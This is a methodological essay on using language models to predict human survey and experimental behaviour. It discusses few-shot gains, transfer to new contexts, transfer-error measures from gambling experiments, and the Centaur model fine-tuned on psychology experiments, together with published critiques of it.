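To choose a prompt wording with only five examples, researchers hid one, predicted it from the other four, and repeated this for each example. The method was only slightly better than picking a wording at random. For the largest model, it found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

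Tuning is a legitimate way to build a good predictor, but if the city used 900 answers, the fair comparison is with a regression fitted to 900 answers, not 300.

Alternatively, the city can set aside 100 of its 300 answers for choosing the wording and keep the other 600 residents for the final score. At the start of an epidemic it might have only a few dozen answers, which would make choosing a good prompt much less reliable.

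### How much examples help

In Beijing, adding examples raised the number of precautions that passed from eight to nine. Other studies also report modest or inconsistent gains.

In the sensor-equipped home, Doctorarastoo and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini predicted the next activity correctly 49.4% of the time with no examples, 52.8% with two and 51.9% with ten. Elsewhere they give 45.4% for no examples, which would make the initial gain larger. One example reduced the average error in an activity's duration from 39.6 to 34.9 minutes, but with ten examples the error rose to 38.6 minutes. More examples also made the model worse at recognising rare activities.

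These results come from one person's routine. Even the prompt with no examples included the person's three latest activities and a short description of the household, which may have left less for the examples to add.

*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with five, using four older models and 11 public datasets. On multiple-choice questions, the examples raised average accuracy from 44.54% to 45.32%. On numerical questions, they lowered the average score from 0.5296 to 0.5154, where higher is better.

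Even the small gain on multiple-choice questions depends on a single dataset, on which one model's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 71.0%. Without that dataset, average accuracy falls from 43.4% with no examples to 42.5% with five.

The effect can also depend on the model. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) simulated 522 real people in an economics experiment. On one question about a music performance, few-shot prompts raised a GPT model's accuracy from 15.65% to 20.05% but cut a Llama model's from 26.41% to 6.85%.

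Examples seem to help more when they are closely related to the answer being predicted. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models predicted the distribution of a group's answers considerably better when the prompt included the group's answers to other questions than when it only described the group. To predict what Democrats and Republicans think about the morality of drinking alcohol, for example, a researcher could include each party's answers about religion or drunk driving.

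In Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects*, Nicole Meister, who worked on this method, says that it predicts opinions better than preferences. Someone who dislikes self-driving cars will probably be wary of other technology too, but knowing that someone likes war books doesn't help much in predicting whether they like mysteries. Examples of a person's answers help only to the extent that those answers are related to the one being predicted.

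A person's earlier answer to the same question is usually much more informative. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six models then predicted each person's final view on a five-point scale.

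When the prompt included the person's real initial view, five of the six models showed no systematic tendency to predict too much or too little agreement, but all six showed one when that view was left out. Descriptions of people's demographics and personality made no consistent difference, so they couldn't replace the initial view.

Even when the models were given participants' real initial views, their predictions were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. They also predicted changes of view too often, and the changes they predicted were too small. Many participants didn't change their minds at all, so repeating the initial view would be a strong baseline. The models may have succeeded more because the prompt included that view than because they could predict how people respond to arguments.

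### Matching behaviour without finding the reason

Even if examples make a model's predictions much more accurate, that doesn't show that the model has found a reason that would apply elsewhere. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) illustrates this with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another. In the paper's invented data, eight players with $20 each offer $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. A model with no special instructions offers only $3 or $4, so the researcher looks for a prompt that brings its offers closer to the players' offers.

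One candidate prompt is "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9." Another is "You are self-interested but fair." Suppose both lead the model to make offers between $6 and $9. The researcher can't choose between them by splitting the eight offers at random and using four to select a prompt and four to test it. Any four of the offers lie between $6 and $9, so both prompts would pass. Collecting 8,000 more offers from the same game wouldn't help, because they would follow the same pattern.

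The few-shot stage has the same weakness, since its examples and test cases also come from one context. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language tasks by checking whether only one rule fits the examples before testing whether a model has found it. The examples from the $20 game fit at least two rules.

In Manning and Horton's example, people offer $1 or $2 when the dictator game has only $5 to divide. The random-number prompt fails in this game because nobody can give away $6 out of $5. A self-interested but fair player, however, might well offer $1 or $2.

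The $5 game still doesn't prove that fairness is the reason. The rule "give away about a third of your money" would also fit both games, with offers of about $6.70 and $1.70. To exclude that explanation, the researcher needs a situation in which fairness and the one-third rule lead to different choices.

Manning and Horton want to predict how people play a game in which three players have $5 each and can put any amount into a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among the players. For each dollar a player contributes, she gets a dollar back and so does each of the others, so contributing costs her nothing. A self-interested but fair player could reasonably put in all $5, while someone following the one-third rule would put in about $1.70.

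## The transfer stage: what changes and how the loss is measured

Manning and Horton's $5 dictator game rules out the random-number prompt because it changes the amount of money available, the one thing that prompt depends on. A transfer test deliberately makes this kind of change. The meaning of its result depends on how the new context differs from the old one and how predictable behaviour was there.

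### What can change

The context the city wants to predict could differ from December in at least seven ways.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| People | The December respondents were office workers, and the city wants to predict pensioners |
| Date | The rules are the same, but it is now a year later |
| Wording | The survey asks how often residents forget their masks, not how often they wear them |
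| Stakes | The fine for breaking an existing mask rule rises from $10 to $200 |
| Rules | Masks become compulsory |
| Available actions | The building opens its stairs, so residents can avoid the lift |
| Type of task | The city wants to predict who will get vaccinated |

Real changes of context usually combine several of these. Between the two Beijing surveys, the people, the date, the epidemic and the rules all changed, so we can't trace a failed prediction to any one of them.

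The way researchers measure behaviour can change too. Researchers who study *external validity*, or whether a finding holds outside the study that produced it, treat this as a separate problem. A model that predicts how often residents say they wear masks may still be wrong about how many masks a camera in the lift would record.

The same literature distinguishes a new mix of familiar conditions from a condition that never occurred in the reference data. Suppose masks were already compulsory in some buildings in December. To predict what would happen if every building had the rule, the city could give more weight to the answers from those buildings, as long as their residents were otherwise similar to residents elsewhere. If masks were voluntary everywhere, the December data would contain no evidence about how people respond to the rule.

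### New situations and new responses

Behaviour can change because people's situations change, or because they respond differently to the same situation. Suppose again that half the December residents are worried about infection, and that 90% of the worried residents and 50% of the others wear masks.

| | Share who are worried | Masks among the worried | Masks among the others | Masks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
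| December | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| More residents worry | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Residents respond differently | 50% | 98% | 90% | 94% |
| Both | 80% | 98% | 90% | 96% |

If more residents worry but nothing else changes, a model that has learned the two December rates needs only the new share of worried residents to correctly predict the overall rate of 82%. Statisticians call this a *covariate shift*, where a covariate is any characteristic the researcher has measured. If the city instead makes masks compulsory and the share of worried residents stays the same, the December rates still give 70%, which is 24 points too low. This is a *conditional shift*, because behaviour has changed among people with the same measured characteristics.

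Conditional shifts are common even when researchers try hard to keep their experiments the same. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, giving 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. They forecast the result at one site from the data at another, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. The results fell outside the forecast ranges too often, so people with the same measured characteristics must have responded differently at different sites. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

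Jin and colleagues did find that the observable covariate shift gives some indication of the hidden conditional shift. On a standard scale, the conditional shift was often the smaller of the two, so a forecaster can use the difference in participants' characteristics to judge how far their responses might differ. But the researchers limit this finding to settings like their own, where experimenters try to copy one another and differences arise by accident. A new law is a deliberate change, and it could greatly alter behaviour without changing anyone's age or education.

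The kind of shift also depends on what the description includes. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of tests on language tasks, give the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The phrase alone is a single input with two correct labels, but naming the product as well makes it two inputs, each with its own label.

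A prompt can describe a new mask rule in the same way. A resident under the rule is then a different input from the same resident without it, which turns the conditional shift into a covariate shift. But the reference data still contain nobody who lived under the rule, so the model has to extrapolate how people would respond to it.

### Why the change has to be named

The word "transfer" is vague on its own, since it could refer to a new sample of office workers or to a new law. Hupkes and colleagues classified more than 400 papers on generalisation by, among other things, the kind of shift they tested. Their categories included "assumed shift", for studies that presented the test data as different from the training data without checking.

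Checking whether a test context is new is particularly hard with language models because the test data must be compared with both the reference data and the model's original training text. In the Beijing study, August 2021 was new relative to the December answers but not relative to GPT-4o's training text. Hupkes and colleagues treat these as two separate shifts, and a researcher who can't see the training text can establish only the shift from reference data to test data.

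Na and colleagues give a good example of how to state what changes. In their bargaining experiments, the reference data come from games with two or three types of chip, and the test data come from different people playing with four. They separately report transfer to an entirely different type of game.

Averaging results over unspecified changes in context can hide a serious failure. *EconCausal* (2025) reports a test in which 19 language models predicted the direction of an economic effect in a given context. Some prompts also included the direction researchers had found for a comparable effect in another context. The two directions differ in 124 of the test's 415 pairs of contexts.

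| Example in the prompt | Accuracy where the directions match (291 pairs) | Accuracy where they differ (124 pairs) | Accuracy on all 415 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 55.8% | 75.1% |
| Unrelated finding | 79.4% | 51.8% | 71.2% |
| Related finding from another context | 87.7% | 44.3% | 74.8% |

A related example raised accuracy when the effect was the same in both contexts and lowered it considerably when the effect differed, so the last column shows almost no overall change. When the directions differed, the models gave the example's direction 44.1% of the time, about as often as the correct one. An unrelated example also lowered accuracy, but by much less, so distraction can explain only part of the larger drop.

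The overall score also depends on how many pairs of each kind the test contains. Copying the example's direction, which is the no-change prediction, would be right for 291 of the 415 pairs, or 70.1%. Both the models and the copying rule would score higher on a test with fewer reversals, although a forecaster mostly needs a model for the cases where the old answer no longer holds.

### Measuring the loss

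Even when the change is clear, an error in the new context is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a model fitted to the December answers has an average error of 0.30 points when it predicts the August answers. The model may have learned something about December that no longer applied, or August behaviour may have been hard for any model to predict.

Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, presents a framework for separating these explanations, developed with Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei and Annie Liang. It starts with data from many contexts, which the team treats as random draws from a common population of contexts, much as a pollster treats respondents as random draws from a population of people. A researcher fits a prediction method to one context and applies it, unchanged, to another. Its average error there is the *transfer error*. The team then divides this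 by two different benchmarks:

normalised transfer error = transfer error / best achievable error in the new context

transfer deterioration = transfer error / the same method's error after refitting in the new context

Like the human ceiling, the best achievable error allows for behaviour that no model could predict. With many answers to each question, a researcher can estimate this error by using the best single prediction for each question, as Liang explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025). In the framework, the benchmark is the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the new context's own data.

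Suppose the model fitted to the December answers has an error of 0.30 on the August answers, and would have an error of 0.24 if the researcher refitted it to August. The best method fitted to August has an error of 0.20. The December model's normalised transfer error is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, so its error is 50% larger than the best method's. Its transfer deterioration is 0.30 / 0.24 = 1.25, so fitting it to December instead of August raises its error by 25%. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of method, which would have a 20% larger error than the best one even with August data (0.24 / 0.20 = 1.2). The two factors multiply to give the total, since 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

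A method can have low deterioration and still predict poorly. A rule that always predicts 3 for every resident has a deterioration of exactly 1 because refitting never changes it. Deterioration shows whether it would be worth collecting new data to refit the model, while the normalised error measures how far the transferred model is from the best available prediction.

### Forecasting the next error

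A city about to introduce a rule can't calculate any of these numbers for the new context, because it has no answers from that context. But if it has data from many earlier contexts, it can measure how well the method transfers among them. It fits the method to one context, tests it on each of the others, and repeats this for every context. With 44 contexts, this gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 transfers. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their errors is a forecast of the error in a 45th context.

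The reliability of that forecast follows from a counting argument. If the new context is just another draw from the same population, then any of the 45 could equally well have been the unseen one. There are 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible transfers among all 45 contexts, and the researcher has observed 1,892 of them, or 95.6%. At least 95% of the observed errors are no larger than their 95th percentile, so at least 0.95 × 0.956 = 90.8% of all the errors aren't either. In general, with *n* observed contexts, *r* of them used for fitting, and the percentile *τ* written as a fraction, the new error stays below the upper limit with probability at least

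*τ* × (*n* − *r*) / (*n* + 1).

The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the new error may fall outside the range up to 9.2% of the time at each end. The range as a whole is therefore guaranteed to contain the new error at least about 81% of the time.

With only two observed contexts, such as December and August, the formula guarantees only a one-third probability that the next error will stay below the upper limit, even if the researcher sets that limit at the larger of the two observed errors (*τ* = 1). A 90% guarantee needs at least 19 contexts. Surveying more residents in December would improve the model's fit, but it wouldn't show how much transfer errors vary between contexts.

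### Flexible algorithms and economic theories

Wu and co-authors applied the framework to gambling experiments. Participants saw a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing, and reported the guaranteed payment they considered equally good, which economists call the *certainty equivalent*. The data came from 44 groups of participants, or subject pools, in 14 papers.

The team compared two economic theories with two flexible algorithms. *Expected utility theory* uses a single number to describe how strongly a person dislikes risk. *Cumulative prospect theory* has four adjustable numbers and also accounts for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. The first algorithm, a *random forest*, builds many decision trees that sort lotteries into groups by prizes and probabilities. Each tree predicts the average answer in a group, and the forest averages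 the trees' predictions. The second, *kernel regression*, gives more weight to answers about similar lotteries.

The flexible algorithms did slightly better than the two theories when the researchers fitted and tested the methods within the same pool. Each algorithm had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, although prospect theory's error was on average only 6% larger than the random forest's. The ranking changed when the researchers fitted a method to one pool and tested it on another.

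| Method | 5th percentile of normalised transfer error | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |

At their best, both methods transferred almost perfectly. But in the worst 5% of transfers, the random forest's error was at least 6.42 times the best achievable error, compared with 2.62 times for prospect theory. A researcher who had tested the methods only within pools would have chosen the random forest without seeing this risk. Wu's abstract calls the result "suggestive evidence" that the algorithms' advantage doesn't reliably carry over to new contexts. That caution seems right, since the result covers only one kind of decision.

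Thirty of the pools came from a single study, one per country. Participants in 29 of these countries valued the same 27 lotteries, and those in the other country valued 23 of them. Among these pools, the ranges of transfer error for the theories and the algorithms were indistinguishable, and the normalised errors were much closer than before. If the random forest had learned the quirks of particular groups of people, it should have transferred poorly here too.

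The people still differed from country to country, so differences in how they responded to the same lottery did not put the random forest at a particular disadvantage. The random forest fell behind when the lotteries changed. The team uses an example to show why. Suppose people in one pool value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree and expected utility theory can both fit this exactly.

| New context | Real answer | Decision tree | Expected utility theory |
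|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same lottery | $4 | $3 | $3 |
| New lottery: 10% chance of $20, otherwise $10 | $11 | $3 | Just under $11 |

With new people and the same lottery, both methods' predictions are off by $1. With the new lottery, the tree still predicts $3, the only answer it was trained on, although nobody would value a lottery that pays at least $10 at only $3. The theory uses that same answer to estimate how much people dislike risk, and this estimate can be applied to any lottery.

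The team then tested whether the lotteries alone, without people's answers, could predict how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory. Predictions based on the lotteries in both pools had 30% of the squared error of a constant guess. The most useful single predictor was whether the prizes varied in the pool used for fitting. In three pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. For transfers from these pools, the simplest rule predicted that the random forest's error would be 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times for all other transfers. Fitting the methods to three pools instead of one narrowed the gap between them, as one would expect if the random forest's main problem was that it had seen too few kinds of lottery.

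### What carries over to language models

None of these methods was a language model, so the sizes of their errors don't carry over to language models. A random forest fitted to one pool is trained only on the answers from that pool. A language model's training data also covers gambling, prices and fear, so it should predict that nobody values a guaranteed $10 at $3, and it may extrapolate much better. But the *EconCausal* results show that a misleading example can cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks might do the same, which is one reason to test Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, on tasks that differ from its training data.

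The measures still apply to a prompted model, because they require only predictions and real answers. The equivalent of refitting is a few-shot test in the new context. To measure how much accuracy the city's model loses by learning from December answers, the researcher would also give it some August answers and have it predict those of the other August residents. The transfer deterioration is the transfer error divided by this few-shot error, with both measured on the same residents.

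The static module in Beijing had no such test, because its few-shot stage used only December answers. The mask predictions passed in December and failed in August. The December examples may have misled the model, or mask wearing may have been harder to predict in August, so that the model would have failed even with August examples. The few-shot gate can't distinguish these explanations because it tests the model only in the old context.

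The lottery results also suggest checking, before running any model, whether the reference data include variation in whatever is about to change. If the fine for not wearing a mask was $10 in every building, the data contain no evidence about the effect of a larger fine, just as a pool with fixed prizes contains none about larger prizes. Any accurate prediction about a $200 fine would have to draw on what the model had learned in training.

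### When the next context is unlike the others

The guarantee for the forecast range depends on the contexts being *exchangeable*. This means that, before anyone sees the results, the new context is no more likely than any of the old ones to have the most unusual result. This assumption is reasonable for another subject pool recruited in much the same way as the first 44.

A deliberately unprecedented policy violates this assumption, because the city knows in advance which context differs from the rest. If masks have been voluntary in all 44 earlier contexts, the 1,892 transfers among them show how much errors vary when masks are voluntary. They give no guarantee about the error once masks are compulsory, no matter how many contexts there are or how small the errors were.

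The method can still work if other places have already made the same change. Suppose 40 cities have surveys from before and after they made masks compulsory. For each city, the researcher can predict the later answers from the earlier ones and record the error. If a 41st city is exchangeable with these, the chance that its error will be the largest is at most 1 in 41, so about 98% of the time its error will be no larger than the largest of the other 40. But the cities that acted early may have had worse outbreaks or more trusting residents, in which case the 41st would not be exchangeable with them. The method can't be used for the first city to try a policy, because no other city has surveys from before and after the change.

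The team also worked out what happens when the new context comes from a somewhat different population. The researcher has to put a limit, Γ, on the difference. If Γ is 2, any given kind of context is at most twice as likely, and at least half as likely, to turn up as the new one as it was among the old ones. The upper limit then has to allow for the worst case within that bound, and its guarantee falls to

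*τ* × (*n* − *r*) / (*n* + Γ²).

With 44 contexts and the 95th percentile, the guarantee is 91% when Γ is 1, 85% when it is 2, and 28% when it is 10. No value of Γ covers a policy that could never have appeared among the old contexts.

Training leakage can break exchangeability even when the policy is ordinary, because the language model may have been trained on results from the old contexts but not from the new one. If so, the forecast of the next error will tend to be too small. Na and colleagues reduced this risk by using three sets of experiments first posted publicly after their main models' knowledge cutoffs.

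## A fine-tuned model on progressively less familiar experiments: Centaur

The random forest was trained on too few kinds of lottery to predict new ones well. A language model fine-tuned on many kinds of experiment might learn patterns in human behaviour that also hold in new experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on new participants and on experiments progressively less like its training data.

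### What Centaur learned from

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, every choice and every result. In a typical experiment, the participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees how many points it gives. Psychologists use these *bandit tasks* to study how people learn from rewards and when they try something new.

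Fine-tuning left Llama's original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. The researchers trained the new weights only to predict the human choices, not the rest of the text. As a control, they scored versions of Llama fine-tuned for other purposes, such as following instructions, role-play and reasoning. None of these predicted people's choices better than the original Llama, so Centaur's gains came from the human data and not from extra training in general.

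### The four main tests

For the first test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and had it predict the choices of the other 10%. The other three tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101.

The second test changed only the story of a task in Psych-101. In the original, participants pick a spaceship, arrive at a planet and ask an alien there for treasure. The test version used magic carpets. The third test added an option to a bandit task. Psych-101 includes the *horizon task*, which has two options, and the test used Maggie's farm, a related task with three. In the fourth, people answered logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test. Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

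The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per choice, where lower is better. A *cognitive model* here is a small mathematical model that psychologists built for one kind of task, such as a formula for how quickly people learn which slot machine pays more.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
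| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option in a bandit task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur had the best score in every row, and on new participants it beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% (e^−0.44) for the choice the person made, and the cognitive models' 0.56 corresponds to 57%. Centaur therefore gave people's actual choices about 1.13 times as much probability (e^0.12), which is a real but modest improvement for any single choice.

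The statistical tests of this gap gave p-values below 0.0001, but they treated 992,867 choices as independent when many came from the same people. With that many choices, almost any difference would be significant, so the low p-values don't mean the gap is large.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six kinds of experiment that were not in Psych-101, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur scored significantly better than Llama on five of them. On the sixth, which involved a long sequence of decisions, the difference was not significant (p = 0.14).

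### How unfamiliar the experiments were

The third option is less novel than it sounds. Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so Centaur had learned from human choices on both sides of the test case. This is like a city predicting the effect of a $50 fine after trying fines of $10 and $200.

The cognitive model's score of 0.98 also makes Centaur look better than it should. Random guessing among three options scores 1.10, so the cognitive model was only slightly better than guessing. Binz and colleagues had fitted it to the two-option horizon task and applied it to Maggie's farm unchanged. This is a fair test of whether the model transfers, but it doesn't show how well it would predict choices in Maggie's farm after refitting. Llama is a more useful comparison, and Centaur gave people's choices about 1.22 times as much probability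 as Llama did.

Logical reasoning was further from the training data, and the gain over Llama was larger, with Centaur giving people's answers about 1.31 times the probability that Llama did. The reason for this gain is harder to identify. Fine-tuning could have taught Centaur something about how people reason, or that their answers are erratic, so that it spread its probability more widely and was penalised less when someone made a mistake. Comparing Centaur with a simple baseline, such as how often people chose each answer, would help to separate these explanations.

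Later studies tested transfer on more experiments, with mixed results. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, on Psych-101. All fourteen predicted the behaviour of new participants in familiar experiments better than the best model that had not been fine-tuned, but only three did so on 18 unfamiliar experiments.

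Model size also mattered much more on unfamiliar experiments. With suitable settings, a model with 0.6 billion weights could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur on familiar experiments, but larger models were clearly better on new ones. A model's score on new participants in familiar experiments is therefore a poor guide to its performance on new tasks. Adding more participants from the same experiments brought diminishing gains, which suggests that a wider range of experiments would be more useful.

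In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected new data from 591 people on 12 tasks. They compared a version of Centaur, averaged over three training runs, with Qwen3-8B, a language model not fine-tuned on human choices.

| Type of task | Centaur version | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit tasks | 0.861 | 0.928 |
| Choices involving risk or delay | 1.069 | 1.031 |
| Categories, estimates and similarity | 0.856 | 0.838 |
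| Cooperation and fairness | 1.043 | 1.053 |

Training on Psych-101 helped with bandit tasks, which are common in that collection. Elsewhere it made little difference or did slight harm.

Later evidence from the Centaur team is more favourable. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the same model did before fine-tuning, with an average standardised effect of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This is compatible with Oh and Gobet's result, because they compared much smaller models with the best untuned model available rather than with the same models before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can improve a model's predictions on new tasks and still leave them less accurate than those of a better model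 that was not trained on the human data.

### Earlier choices in the prompt

In all four main tests, Centaur predicted each choice from a transcript of everything the same participant had done so far. By the fiftieth choice on Maggie's farm, the prompt contained that person's previous 49 choices in the new task. The fine-tuning data came from other experiments, so this was a transfer test, but the prompt also included examples from the new context, as in the few-shot stage.

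A city planning a mask rule would have no comparable data, because no one can record how residents behave under the rule until it takes effect.

The earlier choices may also explain part of Centaur's lead over the cognitive models. Those models could also learn from the rewards in a session, but Binz and colleagues gave each one a single set of parameters for all participants. If one person learns quickly and another slowly, Centaur can infer this from their transcripts, while the cognitive model uses the same learning rate for both. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit such models to each participant, so the comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage.

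Binz and colleagues tested Centaur with and without a participant's earlier choices in two experiments, one about choices between gambles and one about whether to take a smaller payment soon or a larger one later. With the earlier choices, Centaur far exceeded the estimated human ceiling, which assumes that each choice is independent of the others. Without them, it only matched the cognitive models and got about halfway to the ceiling. Its advantage over the cognitive models in these two experiments therefore depended on the earlier choices.

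Describing the participant is a poor substitute for those choices. Binz and colleagues (2026) added details such as age, education, nationality and questionnaire results to the prompts of several models. This had almost no effect on predictions of individual behaviour (standardised effect between −0.02 and 0.02).

Researchers could make such tests more informative by scoring the first choice in a session separately. For that choice, the model has only the instructions and the first situation to go on, much as a city predicting how people will respond to a new rule has only the rule's text.

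### Feeding the model its own choices

When a model predicts a person's choices one at a time, the transcript continues with what the person did, even if the prediction was wrong. In a simulation, the transcript continues with the model's own choice. An early mistake can therefore lead to others, because the model then has to continue a session that no human would have produced.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bandit task in which the better machine changes halfway through. Suppose a participant makes 100 choices, picking machine 1 for the first 55 and machine 2 for the rest. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. But if we use the same rule to simulate a participant, it picks the same machine all 100 times, so the simulation doesn't reproduce the adaptation to change that the experiment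 was about.

In this test of Centaur, the change came after 50 choices. Centaur predicted the choices in the test data better than Llama did, but its own simulated choices shifted only weakly after the change, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's simulated choices looked more like the test data, even though its predictions were worse. The test data came from a simple mathematical model of learning, not from people, which is a weakness of the test.

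The horizon task, which is in Centaur's training data, allowed a more direct comparison with people. Participants have either one or six free choices left, and they explore more with six because they have time to use what they discover. Centaur predicted choices about as well as the cognitive model, but in its own simulated choices it did not explore more when six were left.

That result is hard to reconcile with the simulations Binz and colleagues ran for the original paper. On the same task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people 52.78, and an equivalence test with a three-point margin supported the match. Centaur and people also explored a similar amount. However, Binz and colleagues measured total rewards and a statistical estimate of how much each participant valued new information, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often the simulated participants picked the better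 machine as the session went on. A simulation could earn a realistic total without changing its choices over time as people do.

Namazova and colleagues' third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out from feedback which rule applies and when it changes. In simulations, Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. A cognitive model with four parameters was better than Centaur at both predicting and simulating people's choices. The cognitive model had the advantage of being fitted to other participants in the same test, but Centaur also did badly when compared directly with people.

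Forecasting how people will respond to an untried policy is closer to simulation than to choice-by-choice prediction, because there are no real choices yet to correct the transcript after each prediction. This matters most when earlier behaviour affects later behaviour, for example if residents stop wearing masks after seeing that nobody enforces the rule.

### What happens when parts of the prompt are missing

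A model that has learned how people respond to a task should predict their responses less accurately without information about the task. An *input-removal control* tests this by deleting part of the prompt and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated task information from past choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the prompt left out the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the past choices were missing. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

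In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested three changes to the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the participant's key presses, or replaced the instructions with a command to always press J.

| Change to the prompt | Tasks on which Centaur still beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
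| No instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Instructions to always press J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys pressed | 2 of 4 |

Centaur did significantly better with the original prompt in every comparison, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding had removed. They still conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Even without instructions, the transcript still described each situation and its result, so a careful reader could work out much of the task. The instruction to press J is also an odd test of prediction. The participants never received it, and the transcript showed them pressing other keys, so a good predictor of those participants should ignore it. To find out whether Centaur responds to instructions as people do, researchers would have to give people the same instructions.

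A good score from key presses alone also doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. If someone has pressed the same key nine times in a row, predicting a tenth is sensible whatever the task is. A model that understood the task could therefore score above chance without the task information, contrary to what Liu and Ding expected. Surprisingly, key presses alone were enough for Centaur to beat specialised cognitive models on two tasks, though this may reflect the weakness of those models as much as anything about Centaur.

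Oh and Gobet ran the broadest version of this control, with eight of their smaller models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survived each change:

*R* = (ln *k* − NLL after the change) / (ln *k* − NLL with the full prompt).

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, and ln *k* is the score for guessing among *k* options, which is 0.69 for two options. If a model scores 0.44 with the full prompt and 0.48 without instructions, *R* is 0.21 / 0.25, so the model has kept about 84% of its advantage over guessing.

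| What the prompt contained | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with situations and results made vague ("a shape", "some points") | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the models' predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. But without information about what people had seen or won, the predictions were worse than guessing. So, on average, these models did not succeed just by continuing a pattern of key presses. Oh and Gobet think Xie and Zhu's finding holds for the sequential tasks they examined but not for most experiments.

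The researchers also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in a task with independent questions, but it did change them in an experiment on delayed payments, where the order carries information because each offer depends on the person's previous answer.

These results come from models with at most 14 billion weights, so they don't settle what the original Centaur does. Past choices can't contain less than no information, so a negative *R*, which is a score below guessing, means that the models made confident mistakes on a kind of prompt they had never seen. To learn how much past choices can predict by themselves, a researcher would have to train a new model on prompts that contain only those choices, because deleting text from an existing model's prompt shows only how much that model depends on the text.

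The control is still easy to run and useful, provided that the researcher removes the information that is supposed to drive the prediction. For the August forecast, the city could delete the sentence saying that masks are now compulsory. If the forecast stays the same, the model did not use the rule, even if the forecast proves accurate. The city could also replace the sentence with one saying that masks are still voluntary, which avoids an unusual prompt. The researcher should compare the model's accuracy on the stripped-down prompt with that of a simple baseline given the same information, such as repeating each person's last choice, because chance is too easy to beat.

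### Prediction without an explanation

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Binz and colleagues never subjected Centaur to severe tests. A high average score across millions of choices can hide a failure to reproduce the effects psychologists use to distinguish theories. Bowers and colleagues also say Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, mentions critics' examples of Centaur recalling far too many digits and responding at superhuman speed.

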